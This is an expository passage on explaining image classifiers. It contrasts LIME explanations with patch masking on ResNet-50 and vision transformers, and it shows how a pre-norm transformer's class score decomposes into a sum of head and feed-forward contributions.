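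Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations using eight different colours for the hidden patches. On ResNet-50, two explanations of the same image agreed on the most important patches hardly more often than random choices would. On the transformer, the explanations always agreed, but only because patches were hidden by leaving out their tokens, which doesn't involve a colour. Removing this arbitrary choice makes the explanations consistent but doesn't show that they are right. The earlier test, in which the transformer's own ranking beat a random one, is better evidence of that.

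Convolutional networks can learn to cope with missing patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its own LIME explanation did better than the others, as it should. The transformer didn't need retraining. Retraining takes computation and produces a different network from the one someone wanted to explain.

Not every transformer has this advantage. Swin, for example, merges neighbouring patches between stages, so it needs a complete grid too. The advantage also doesn't solve the problems of deleting words from a text.

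*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the contrast, using masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the hidden tokens are left out. Like the original study, it compares two ways of removing patches as well as two network designs. Neither this paper nor the 2026 study of human understanding is a controlled comparison of transformers with convolutional networks. The study by Jiang and colleagues is still the closest to one.

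### Adding up the components

Skip connections offer another possible advantage in a transformer that normalises before each block, because its final running vector is a sum of component outputs. If the final layer normalisation's standard deviation is held fixed, the last steps are linear. Apart from constants, the score for class $c$ is then

$$s_c=w_c\cdot\Big(x_0+\sum_{\ell,h}a_{\ell h}+\sum_{\ell}m_\ell\Big)$$

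where $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{\ell h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is that of the layer's feed-forward block. The vector $w_c$ combines the normalisation with the classifier's weights for the class. If the starting vector contributes 0.5 to the score, one head 2 and one feed-forward block −0.5, they add up to 2. The study of CLIP's heads for shapes and locations relied on a sum of this kind.

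VGG has no skip connections, so its last layer receives only the output of the layer before. ResNet-50 has them, but it applies a ReLU after each addition. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block adds −5, the result is 0 instead of −2, so the two contributions no longer add up to what the next layer receives. A convolutional network without that ReLU would allow a similar sum, at least between the layers that shrink its feature maps. A transformer that normalises after each addition, as the original does, rescales the running vector every time, which makes the sum harder to use.

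The sum also counts only each component's direct contribution to the score. The head that supplies an induction head with information about which token came before may contribute almost nothing by this measure, although the induction head can't work without it.
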